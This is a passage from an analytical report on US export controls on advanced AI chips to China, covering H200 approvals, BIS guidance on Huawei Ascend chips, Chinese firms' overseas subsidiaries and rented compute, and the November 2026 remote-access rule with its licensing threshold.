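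Chinese commentators disagreed about whether to accept the H200. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* describes one camp that wanted the best chips available so that Chinese AI would not fall behind, and another that feared China would again depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off. The second camp had a strong example in the H20, which the US government had blocked a little over a year after sales began.

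In mid-January 2026 Chinese customs officers told shipping agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy them only if necessary. One of Reuters' sources called this "basically a ban for now". The government discussed exemptions for research and development with universities, which might have helped some labs. Later that month it agreed to admit several hundred thousand of the chips, Reuters reported, but few arrived.

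By May the US Commerce Department had approved about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the retailer JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said China "chose not to" approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

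That month officials in Beijing reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s for training but should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. The total might be under 200,000, far below the roughly 750,000 that the American approvals allowed, so Chinese policy had become the tighter limit. Reserving H200s for training also suited the hardware, since Ascend chips lag furthest behind in training.

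Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, after telling investors in August that it was effectively shut out of the market. At $27,000 each, that would be at most about 89,000 H200s. Several large internet companies each received about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

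The same Reuters story, carried by CNA, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. At the same price those chips would be worth about $16 billion, far more than Nvidia's reported sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or one of the figures is wrong. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips there have already cleared US export controls and need only Beijing's approval.

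On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. H200s remain eligible for licences, so a later restart would not need a new rule.

Scarcity has raised prices. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on China's unofficial market, three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Reuters found from tenders and academic papers that Chinese universities have looked for H200s through unofficial channels. An American company's lab cannot buy them that way without its parent breaking US law.

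Chinese companies have turned to the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that needs no American licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million at about $11,400 each, mostly for inference, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Nvidia has told its partners that they might receive only 5% to 10% of what they asked for. The card has 84 gigabytes of memory, about as much as an H100, but Nvidia did not design it to be linked in large numbers. A lab that managed to buy a few could run and fine-tune small models on them.

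Reporters have not named any American-owned lab among the buyers. Even with an American licence, such a lab in China would need Beijing's permission to import the chips.

### The legal risk of using Ascend chips

A Chinese company that cannot get H200s can buy Ascend chips, but it could be a crime for an American company's lab in the same city to do so. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (13 May 2025) warns companies about using advanced chips designed in China. General Prohibition 10, a clause in the US export regulations, forbids anyone to buy, use, sell, finance or service an item that falls under the regulations while knowing that someone broke them in connection with it.

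BIS applied the clause to Chinese chips by reasoning that nearly all advanced ones fall under US regulations, because their makers use American design software or factory equipment that depends on American technology. Sending the design to the factory and sending the finished chip back would therefore each have required a licence. Since BIS had probably not granted those licences, it concluded that the chips were probably illegal. Publishing this reasoning made it hard for a company to claim later that it didn't know.

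According to the Institute for Progress, US officials learned that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips. A die is the piece of silicon inside a chip's package.

BIS softened its public wording within days. It first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke US export controls, but the Japan Times reported that it had replaced this with a warning about "the risks of using" advanced Chinese chips. The guidance document is also worded in terms of risk, and BIS does not appear to have replaced it since. But it still addresses companies in the United States and abroad, and lists prison and the loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control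 Rule* (2025), read the guidance as amounting to a prohibition and noted that none of the usual licence exceptions apply.

The warning formally covers DeepSeek as much as Microsoft, but Microsoft has more to lose by ignoring it. Its executives live in the United States, and it ships controlled products all over the world. A Chinese company that has already lost access to American chips has little reason to fear losing it again, and US prosecutors can rarely reach its staff. Chinese companies with large foreign businesses, such as ByteDance, are somewhere in between.

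The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It omits the 950 series, which Huawei had not yet announced. But BIS wrote that the list was incomplete and that the presumption covers any Chinese-designed chip that meets the control limits. The 950DT has a TPP of about 8,000, well above the limit of 4,800. A lab could use weaker Chinese chips that fall below all the limits. If Tesla's Shanghai centre does run on Chinese hardware, it is more likely to use chips of that kind than the Ascend 910C.

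BIS officials have read the clause broadly. They told industry groups that updating software that supports an Ascend chip would count as servicing the chip, according to *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (2025) by Peter Lichtenbaum, a lawyer who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department. They said they would also act against a company that supplied a part knowing that someone else would build it into an Ascend server. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because the supplier of a part arguably does nothing to the chip itself, but few companies would want to be the test case.

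That reading would affect American engineers in China who never train a model. Someone in Shanghai who fixes a bug so that a program runs on Ascend might be servicing the chip, even if a Chinese customer owns every Ascend involved. American companies therefore have a reason to keep their Chinese offices away from CANN altogether, which prevents their staff from gaining the experience that makes it easier to leave CUDA.

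The one exception is that BIS will not pursue a company that obtains an advanced Chinese chip solely to find out what it can do, for instance by taking it apart. Microsoft's lab could buy an Ascend 950DT and measure its speed, but training a model on it for research would go beyond technical evaluation.

The clause forbids use as well as purchase, so it also covers an American lab that rents Ascend chips from a Chinese cloud company. It is less clear whether it applies when the lab's staff send questions to a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek runs on Ascend chips, since they never operate the hardware and may not know which chips produced the answer. The guidance does not address this case, and a cautious company might ask its supplier which chips it uses.

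## Chinese companies' subsidiaries buying chips outside China

A Chinese company could get around its own government's limits by buying chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore, because Chinese customs officers can hold up H200s shipped to Beijing but not chips shipped to those countries. The company was still subject to American law, and between May 2025 and May 2026 companies disagreed about whether BIS was enforcing the part that applied to them.

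The chips on sale outside China were far better than those in China. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, 15 times the H20's and three times that of Huawei's Ascend 910C. A subsidiary with B200s would have been better equipped than its parent's lab in Beijing. Microsoft and Tesla, by contrast, had their best computing at home and their restricted sites abroad.

### How the headquarters rule lost its clear status

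From 17 November 2023, the headquarters rule required a licence before anyone could send controlled chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. If a Shenzhen-based group owns a Singapore company through a holding company in the Cayman Islands, the seller has to trace the ownership up to Shenzhen, and BIS reviews the licence application with a presumption of denial.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes how the headquarters rule then changed. BIS had put the rule in section 744.23 of the export regulations, which restricts certain buyers and uses. It covered ".a" chips, the most powerful category, which includes the H100 and the Blackwells, and ".b" chips, which are somewhat weaker. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for ".a" chips to section 742.6, as part of a new worldwide licence requirement.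 Because that requirement applied to every foreign buyer, a separate rule for Chinese-owned buyers was largely unnecessary.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule's worldwide licence requirement had absorbed the earlier requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries, so it was unclear whether those subsidiaries still needed a licence. A seller could conclude that both requirements were suspended and ship B200s to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence. Or it could conclude that BIS had dropped only what the AI Diffusion Rule added, in which case Chinese subsidiaries there still needed a licence and most other buyers did not.

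Under the first reading, a Chinese subsidiary would have faced more paperwork for a weak chip than for a B200, because the ".b" chips had stayed in section 744.23, which BIS was still enforcing. BIS is very unlikely to have wanted that. Some lawyers took the second reading from the start. *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a law firm's note on Mondaq from May 2025, included the licence requirement for companies with a parent in China among the older controls that BIS had announced no plans to change. A careful lawyer would probably have told a seller that month that the requirement still stood.

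On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect because BIS had not finished repealing it. GAO also found that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress first.

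The lawyers Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the decision probably changed little in practice. But the decision weakens the claim that Chinese subsidiaries could buy chips legally during that year, since an agency's promise not to enforce a requirement does not repeal it.

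### The guidance of 31 May 2026

At the end of May, an unsigned paper circulated in Washington claiming that "the floodgates have quietly opened", according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). Two days after the date on the paper, BIS said it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries.

BIS reached this position by dividing the worldwide requirement in two. It would continue not to enforce the part that depended only on a chip's destination, but it would enforce the requirement for chips meant for buyers covered by the headquarters rule. BIS said its promise not to enforce had never covered the headquarters rule, because that rule was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. This is the second reading, and the more sensible one, though BIS could have avoided confusion by putting it in writing a year earlier.

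The guidance also does not require "bona fide" data-centre operators that otherwise follow the export rules to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already have, "until further notice". This matters because of General Prohibition 10, the clause BIS had applied to Huawei's Ascend chips. Under it, if a seller sent B200s to a Chinese subsidiary without a required licence, anyone who knew that and then ran or repaired them could be breaking the law too.

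It is unclear whom this protects. Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that BIS did not define "bona fide operators" or say when further notice might come. A Malaysian company that hosts other firms' servers probably qualifies. A Chinese subsidiary that bought Blackwells without a licence has a weaker case, because it is unclear whether the subsidiary was otherwise following the rules.

The sellers got no such relief. BIS directed readers to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own violation in the hope of a lighter penalty, and Crowell & Moring (2026) advised companies to consider whether to use it. Confusion about the rules would help a seller most in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove a wilful violation, because BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent.

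The guidance meant that research sites could keep using the chips they had but were unlikely to get more. According to Asia Times (2026), a Tianjin writer who uses the name Ling Gen said that AI companies could manage for now with their existing chips but would run into trouble when they moved to larger models. He also complained that BIS had set no transition period, leaving the legal status of orders already signed or at sea uncertain. According to BIS, however, sellers had needed a licence for those orders all along.

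The January 2026 opening for H200s excluded Chinese companies' sites abroad, so the affected data centres could not switch to those chips, as he suggested they might.

BIS gave the "further notice" within six months, in a rule issued in November 2026. The rule gives data centres that already supply significant computing power to Chinese-owned companies 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

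### Clarification or new restriction

On 4 June, China's Commerce Ministry objected to the controls as a whole. Its spokesperson, He Yongqian, said that the United States was abusing export controls in the name of national security, harming Chinese companies and disrupting global semiconductor supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). She called on Washington to end what she described as discriminatory measures. In the remarks Xinhua carried, she did not dispute BIS's account of its own rules or say how many chips Chinese subsidiaries had bought.

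Trade lawyers were calmer, seeing the document as a clarification and expecting it to have limited effects, according to *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026). Crowell & Moring wrote that BIS had resolved an ambiguity and that the 2023 requirement remained in force. BIS also used the word "clarifying" when it spoke to Reuters.

Ling Gen replied that a clarification can hurt more than a new rule, and that Washington was admitting to a loophole it had created. The lawyers are right that the text of the regulations did not change, but he is also right about the effect on what suppliers would ship. He reported that some were already holding back. How much the guidance mattered to Chinese companies therefore depends on how many chips their subsidiaries had been buying.

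In November BIS explained its 2023 rule further. It said the rule had always covered chips that a Chinese company bought "directly or indirectly", even if another company took delivery, and it told violators to disclose what they had done. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts "clarification" in quotation marks when describing this. The scepticism seems fair, because a subsidiary that paid a Malaysian distributor to hold the chips could reasonably have read the 2023 text as applying only to the company that received them.

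### How many chips the subsidiaries bought

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who specialises in technology and national security, wrote on the day of the guidance that the loophole had let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy Blackwell chips without a licence, and that they had been doing so "very likely at scale". The next day he said the purchases had been legal, and blamed BIS for announcing that it would stop enforcing certain rules without making clear which ones.

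One unnamed person in the chip industry, whom Reuters described as having deep knowledge of the supply chain, put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Reuters said the total was unclear. Asia Times later wrote of "industry estimates", but it was citing Reuters, so this is still one person's estimate.

The number is at least possible. On the lowest reading, 200,000 B200s would cost about $14 billion, based on the price of a Malaysian project described below. Chinese companies could have afforded that, since ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have offered more than twice as much for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 cards. The chips would fill about 2,800 of Nvidia's 72-chip racks and draw roughly 330 megawatts before cooling, a lot of electricity but not too much for a region that has been building data centres quickly. They would be as fast at arithmetic as about 455,000 H100s, nine times as many as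 Tesla had in its Texas cluster at the end of 2024.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of America's most advanced AI chips. But import figures do not show who owns the chips, and many belonged to local cloud companies that rented them out. According to the article, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips in this period, though they seemed able to rent them.

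An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company because a Commerce Department letter had already imposed a licence requirement on it, so it could not ship the chips. The official and McGuire could both be right, because the letter bound only Nvidia. Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers that build them into servers and resell them. A server maker without its own letter had only the general rule to follow, and that rule was in doubt. A Chinese subsidiary could therefore have bought Blackwell chips from a server maker when Nvidia would not have sold them to it directly. AMD did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

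Nvidia also had good reason to deny selling the chips, since an admission would have meant confessing to a violation. McGuire's claim would be more convincing if he had named a buyer. The guidance is some evidence that data centres did receive chips improperly, because BIS would have had little reason to tell them they could keep running their chips if it believed none had, but it isn't evidence that the number was in the hundreds of thousands.

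US officials have also investigated whether some chips sent to Southeast Asia went on to China, which would be smuggling under any interpretation of the rules.

### ByteDance and Alibaba abroad

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has the best-documented project of this kind. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of March 2026, ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Nvidia Blackwell systems containing some 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. ByteDance planned to use them for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide.

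The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip including the rest of the system. Aolani was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, Reuters reported, so it would be growing about 25-fold, largely to serve one customer.

If all 36,000 chips worked on one training run at 35% of their peak speed, they could repeat the pretraining of DeepSeek's V3 in about 32 hours, compared with the 54 days DeepSeek took. In practice, ByteDance would divide the chips between experiments and customers, and each researcher would get a small part of them. But a team with a tenth of the cluster could complete a run of that size in two weeks, so it could test a new design and revise it several times in a season. ByteDance's model-development group, Seed, has researchers in Singapore, China and the United States, and the Singapore staff are the obvious users of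 a cluster in a neighboring country.

Aolani, rather than a ByteDance subsidiary, owns the hardware. By McGuire's account, ByteDance had been able to buy B200s through a subsidiary in Singapore for ten months when the report came out, but it let a much smaller company own $2.5 billion of equipment instead. ByteDance may have wanted to spread the cost or get the chips sooner, but its lawyers may also have doubted that buying was legal. If the largest Chinese companies generally shared that doubt, their subsidiaries probably bought fewer chips than McGuire thought.

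It is less clear whether Alibaba has bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* reports that US officials worried companies such as Alibaba could buy Blackwell systems through overseas subsidiaries in most countries outside China, but this doesn't show that Alibaba did so. Its cloud business runs data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, mainly for paying customers, so it would have had a commercial use for the chips there even without a research lab.

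The May guidance had little effect on ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani. BIS had confirmed that a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary, but it had not yet said whether a chip also counts as "for" a Chinese customer when a Malaysian company buys it mainly to serve that one customer.

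## Renting computing in third countries and the rule of November 2026

In November 2026, BIS said that if a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, the chips going there are "for" that company and the seller needs a licence. It added that this had been true since 2023. Most of the industry had assumed that no licence was needed, and a large rental business had grown up on that assumption.

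### Why renting seemed lawful

BIS had long told companies that supplying computing power over a network was a service outside its regulations, as WilmerHale notes, so renting a server in Malaysia needed no licence. The tenant could also download the finished model, because BIS never enforced its control on model parameters. The November rule deletes that control. A Malaysian-owned data centre could buy the chips freely, since neither the headquarters rule nor the location rule applied to it at the time.

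The headquarters rule of 2023 left it unclear whether a company with a Chinese parent could rent computing power abroad. The rule covers chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and "for" can mean more than "delivered to". But as the National Law Review points out, the rule did not expressly cover a data centre selling computing power to such an entity. Lawyers could reasonably tell a client that buying the chips was forbidden but renting computing power was allowed.

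### Megaspeed and the Chinese tenants

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, which held the data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, or about 2,400 chips at eight per server. Tesla could not have taken its Chinese driving video abroad this way, because China treats large collections of such footage as important data. A company training on text and ordinary images has more freedom to move its data.

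In November 2025 the same newspaper traced a lease by a smaller company, the Shanghai AI start-up INF Tech. Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks for about $100 million and installed them in Jakarta. INF Tech rented them, gaining the use of about 2,300 chips that export controls barred it from buying directly.

Larger Chinese companies signed larger contracts. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a Japanese company with about 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka, was providing much of that capacity to Tencent. ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani in Malaysia was for some 36,000 B200s.

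Megaspeed, a Singapore company, became the best-known company in the trade because investigators suspected it of doing more than renting out computing. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products in roughly two years, according to the *New York Times* in October 2025. Its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia appeared to serve customers in China remotely. At the $69,000 per chip that Aolani's systems cost, $2 billion would buy about 29,000 B200s, or a larger number of chips if many were older models.

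American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get around the controls, and the police in Singapore were looking into it too. Nvidia said it had found no sign that the chips had been diverted. Megaspeed's business was the same as Indosat's if the chips stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia, but it involved smuggling if some went on to China.

The affair was still growing when BIS released its rule. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, and the US government reportedly wanted to put the company on a restricted list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes both points to TechCrunch. The timing probably helped the rule's supporters in Washington, though officials must have drafted the 132-page rule well before then.

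### Which Chinese models came from rented chips

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The practice had increased after the US government restricted the H20 that April. This is the most direct evidence that Chinese companies trained leading models on rented chips, but the report relies on unnamed sources and does not specify how much of the work on any one model took place abroad. A company might pretrain a model in Malaysia and do the reinforcement learning in China, or the reverse.

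The same report named DeepSeek as an exception that trained its models inside China. A former OpenAI researcher has since found signs that DeepSeek's latest model was trained on Blackwell chips. A model's code and number formats can indicate which type of chip its engineers had in mind, but not which country the chips were in. DeepSeek could have rented Blackwells abroad, bought them through a subsidiary while the rules were unclear, or used smuggled ones. *The Information* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwells, but Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this.

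The distinction matters for judging the November rule. If the newspaper's sources are right, a rule on renting would have slowed Alibaba and ByteDance, but it would not have affected Blackwells already in China.

### The threshold

BIS released the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send controlled chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in question:

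**12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s**

In newer hardware that is about 333 B200s, so five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would exceed the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice as much.

If 758 H100s run for 90 days at 35% of their peak speed, they complete:

**758 × 989 trillion × 0.35 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations**

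That would be enough to train GPT-3 six times, but it is only about 60% of the computing needed to pretrain DeepSeek's V3, which would take this cluster 145 days. Microsoft's Phi-4 would take about 53 days. The same amount of computing would easily cover all the work in the six papers from Microsoft's Beijing lab. A Chinese company's lab in Singapore can therefore keep doing a good deal of research on rented chips without anyone applying for a licence, but it cannot train a large model at a competitive pace.

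The known leases are far above the threshold. The table assumes that all the chips are B200s and the Chinese tenant uses all of them, so the Tencent figure is an upper limit.

| Arrangement | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech in Jakarta | about 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent in Osaka | up to 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |
| ByteDance in Malaysia | 36,000 | 1.3 billion | 108 |

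The limit applies to how much computing power is available at once, regardless of how long anyone uses it. A tenant with 7,580 H100s for nine days does the same amount of computing as one with 758 for 90 days, but only the first needs a licence. The rule therefore suits projects that can run slowly better than urgent ones.

The limit also doesn't account for memory, which TPP has never measured. A tenant at the limit could have 758 H200s or about 200 B300s, and the H200s together would read from memory about twice as fast. A lab that mostly runs models, or generates attempts for reinforcement learning, would do better with the older H200s.

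Law firms differ in how they describe whose computing power counts towards the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power supplied to "a" company from a restricted country, while Holland & Knight refers to "companies". If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s from the same data centre, none of them is near a limit that applies to each tenant, but the data centre has passed a limit that applies to all of them together. BIS's explanation uses the plural, so a careful operator would add up the computing power rented by all its Chinese tenants.

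### Linked data centres

The rule counts "linked data centers" together, whether the link is physical or digital, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. Sites count as linked if they share resources, balance work between them or copy data so that they operate as one.

It seems a tenant could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated companies, because the rule measures what a data centre supplies and these data centres would be unconnected. This would be of little use for one large training run, but it would suit a lab with many small experiments, since each can run in a different country. If the tenant connected the sites with its own software, BIS could argue that they had become linked.

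### Knowledge and customer checks

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which export law defines to include awareness of a high probability of that use. The seller must also obtain records of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data centre will not or cannot supply these records, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the restricted use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

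This puts most of the burden on companies that never deal with China. A Norwegian data centre that wants Nvidia servers must now be able to tell its supplier who owns its tenants. A supplier that doesn't ask is worse off than one that asks and gets a reassuring answer.

The checks also have to go beyond the tenant named on the contract. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or provides models to one. The last category could be broad. If Microsoft uses data centres abroad to run the OpenAI models it sells to Chinese companies, that computing might count towards the limit even though no Chinese company rents a chip.

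A data centre can also become subject to the rule after it has received its chips. If it begins to supply Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer, for which the owner or operator needs authorisation, even though the chips have not moved. Export law already defines a transfer within a country to include a change in how an item is used. For shipments made without a licence from 19 November, the seller must warn the recipient of this in writing.

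### The older control and its 50% test

A rental below 12 million TPP can still fall under the 2023 headquarters rule, which has no minimum size as BIS reads it. The rule applies whenever a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary remote user, meaning it uses more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power. For example, a data centre with 100 H100s that rents 60 of them to a company from Shenzhen would be far below the new threshold but still covered by the 2023 rule.

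BIS reviews applications under the new control case by case, with no licence exceptions, but applies a presumption of denial under the headquarters rule. The cluster that Aolani was building largely for ByteDance would probably fall under both controls, so the presumption of denial would apply.

There is good reason to doubt that BIS understood the headquarters rule this way in 2023. When it replied that year to a complaint about Chinese companies renting servers, it said it was still considering what to do, which would have been odd if it had just restricted the practice. BIS's best defence is that the reply was about renting in general, while the rule covered only tenants who took up most of a data centre. But BIS did not publish the 50% figure until three years later, and a seller could hardly have guessed it.

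### Ninety days for existing services

The 90 days for data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold run from 19 November 2026 to 17 February 2027. National Law Review (2026) and Katten say that an operator must obtain its licence by then, so applying is not enough. An operator that misses the deadline risks losing future access to American chips.

If ByteDance had full use of 36,000 B200s for the whole 90-day grace period, it could repeat the pretraining of V3 about 67 times, or do a single run about 67 times as large. Tenants therefore have a strong incentive to move their biggest training runs forward to this winter. The grace period applies only to the new control, and BIS has offered no equivalent to the tenants it says were breaking the old one.

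Sellers got a shorter transition. Chips already on their way on 19 November fall under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

Computing used only for a "commercial recommender system" does not count towards the threshold. BIS defines this as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, based on information such as a user's behaviour or past purchases. Any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier has to file a report naming the customer, the amount of computing and the checks it has made.

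TikTok's feed is an obvious example of what the exclusion covers, so ByteDance could keep a good part of its commercial computing abroad. The exclusion doesn't help its researchers, because a cluster that ranks videos by day and trains a language model at night does not meet the "exclusively" requirement. Retailers and social networks cannot yet be sure of the exclusion either. Katten points out that BIS, in its explanation of the rule, says operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, which contradicts the exclusion. The text of a regulation normally prevails over the explanation that precedes it.

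### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 rule extends the location rule to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. Anyone sending controlled chips there now needs a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS will review applications case by case, considering how well each country controls exports and cooperates on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Malaysia's trade minister had already said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

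Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, so Microsoft can still install H100s at its Singapore lab without a licence. Whoever ships the chips must still file a report with BIS by the first business day of the following month, listing the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

Until November, a Japanese or German company's lab in Singapore could buy B200s as freely as Microsoft's. It now has to apply for a licence, while American companies' labs are exempt. The headquarters rule already covered Chinese companies' labs there.

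The exemption covers only this new location requirement. An American cloud company whose data centre in Malaysia supplies Chinese tenants with more than 12 million TPP still needs a licence for more chips, like any other company. A separate requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates and exempts only transactions between parties that the US government has approved in advance.

### Chips made in foreign factories

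A Chinese company can also avoid buying American chips by designing its own and paying a foreign factory to make them. Since January 2025 BIS has presumed that chips made with advanced processes are controlled data-centre chips unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule removes two of the ways to show otherwise when the designer or its parent is in a listed country or one of the five newly controlled ones. In those cases, BIS must generally have approved or authorised the designer.

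Under a second change, which applies everywhere, factories and companies that package and test chips need a licence to pass on an advanced data-centre chip unless its designer is approved or authorised. Holland & Knight warns that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or two groups of partner countries can qualify as authorised. Israel is in neither group, so Israeli designers without BIS's approval face immediate disruption.

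The important words for research sites are "located in". If an American start-up designs chips through a subsidiary in Shanghai, the factory that makes them could have to treat the subsidiary as a Chinese designer, despite its American parent. Nvidia's engineers in Shanghai are in a much stronger position if Nvidia itself is the approved designer of the chip.

### Whether an American lab in China is a restricted user

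Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) implies that Microsoft Research Asia, which is in Beijing, is a restricted user. It describes restricted users as entities "located in, headquartered in, or owned or controlled by" people or entities in China and the other listed countries. If Jones Day is right, Microsoft would need a licence before adding chips to a foreign data centre where the lab uses more than 758 H100s' worth of computing.

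The other firms describe a narrower test that depends only on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. They include Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), A&O Shearman, Katten and Holland & Knight. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes BIS on data centres that supply "companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau".

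The narrower reading is almost certainly correct. The phrase "located in" appears in the rule's note on customer checks, which directs sellers to find out whether a data centre's customers are owned or controlled by persons located or headquartered in a restricted country. That check concerns the customer's owners, and Microsoft's are not in Beijing. Jones Day seems to have merged this note with the test for needing a licence.

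BIS also used "located in" elsewhere when it meant location. Its changes for chip factories treat a designer's location separately from its parent's headquarters. In the January 2026 rule on H200s, BIS asked sellers to list remote users located in China as well as those with a parent there. It could have used the same wording in the remote-access test if it had wanted to cover every user in China.

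The test covers a company that is headquartered in China *or* whose ultimate parent is. Many American companies run their Chinese labs through a local subsidiary with its own head office in Beijing or Shanghai, and on a very literal reading, that subsidiary might count as headquartered in China regardless of who owns it. The 2022 exception for chipmaking equipment suggests otherwise. It covered users in China with headquarters in the United States, which makes sense only if a subsidiary is treated as headquartered where its parent is.

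So an American lab in China can still log in to its parent's servers:

- **Servers in the United States.** The rule does not reach them, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported.
- **Servers in Ireland, Japan or Canada.** The lab is not a restricted user, so its use does not count towards the 12 million.
- **Servers in Singapore, Malaysia or the other three countries.** The parent is exempt from the new location requirement if the monthly reports are filed.

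The lab can also download the models it trains there, since the control on model parameters no longer applies. If a Chinese partner owns or controls most of a joint venture, the venture's ultimate parent may be Chinese, in which case its staff would lose this access above the threshold.

Even a wholly American lab could be affected indirectly. Azure also rents chips to Chinese customers. If their use of a group of linked data centres passes the threshold, Microsoft would need a licence to add chips there, and the Beijing lab would be waiting for the same chips. A cautious compliance department might also follow Jones Day's wording and limit what staff in China can use. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so American companies can ask for a sentence that settles the matter.

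The first bullet also applies to Chinese companies. As written, the rule does not stop ByteDance's researchers in Singapore from renting a thousand H100s in Texas. This is a striking omission in a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips. The government may feel that it can watch American data centres by other means, and American cloud companies may turn such customers away without being told to.

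### The case for the rule

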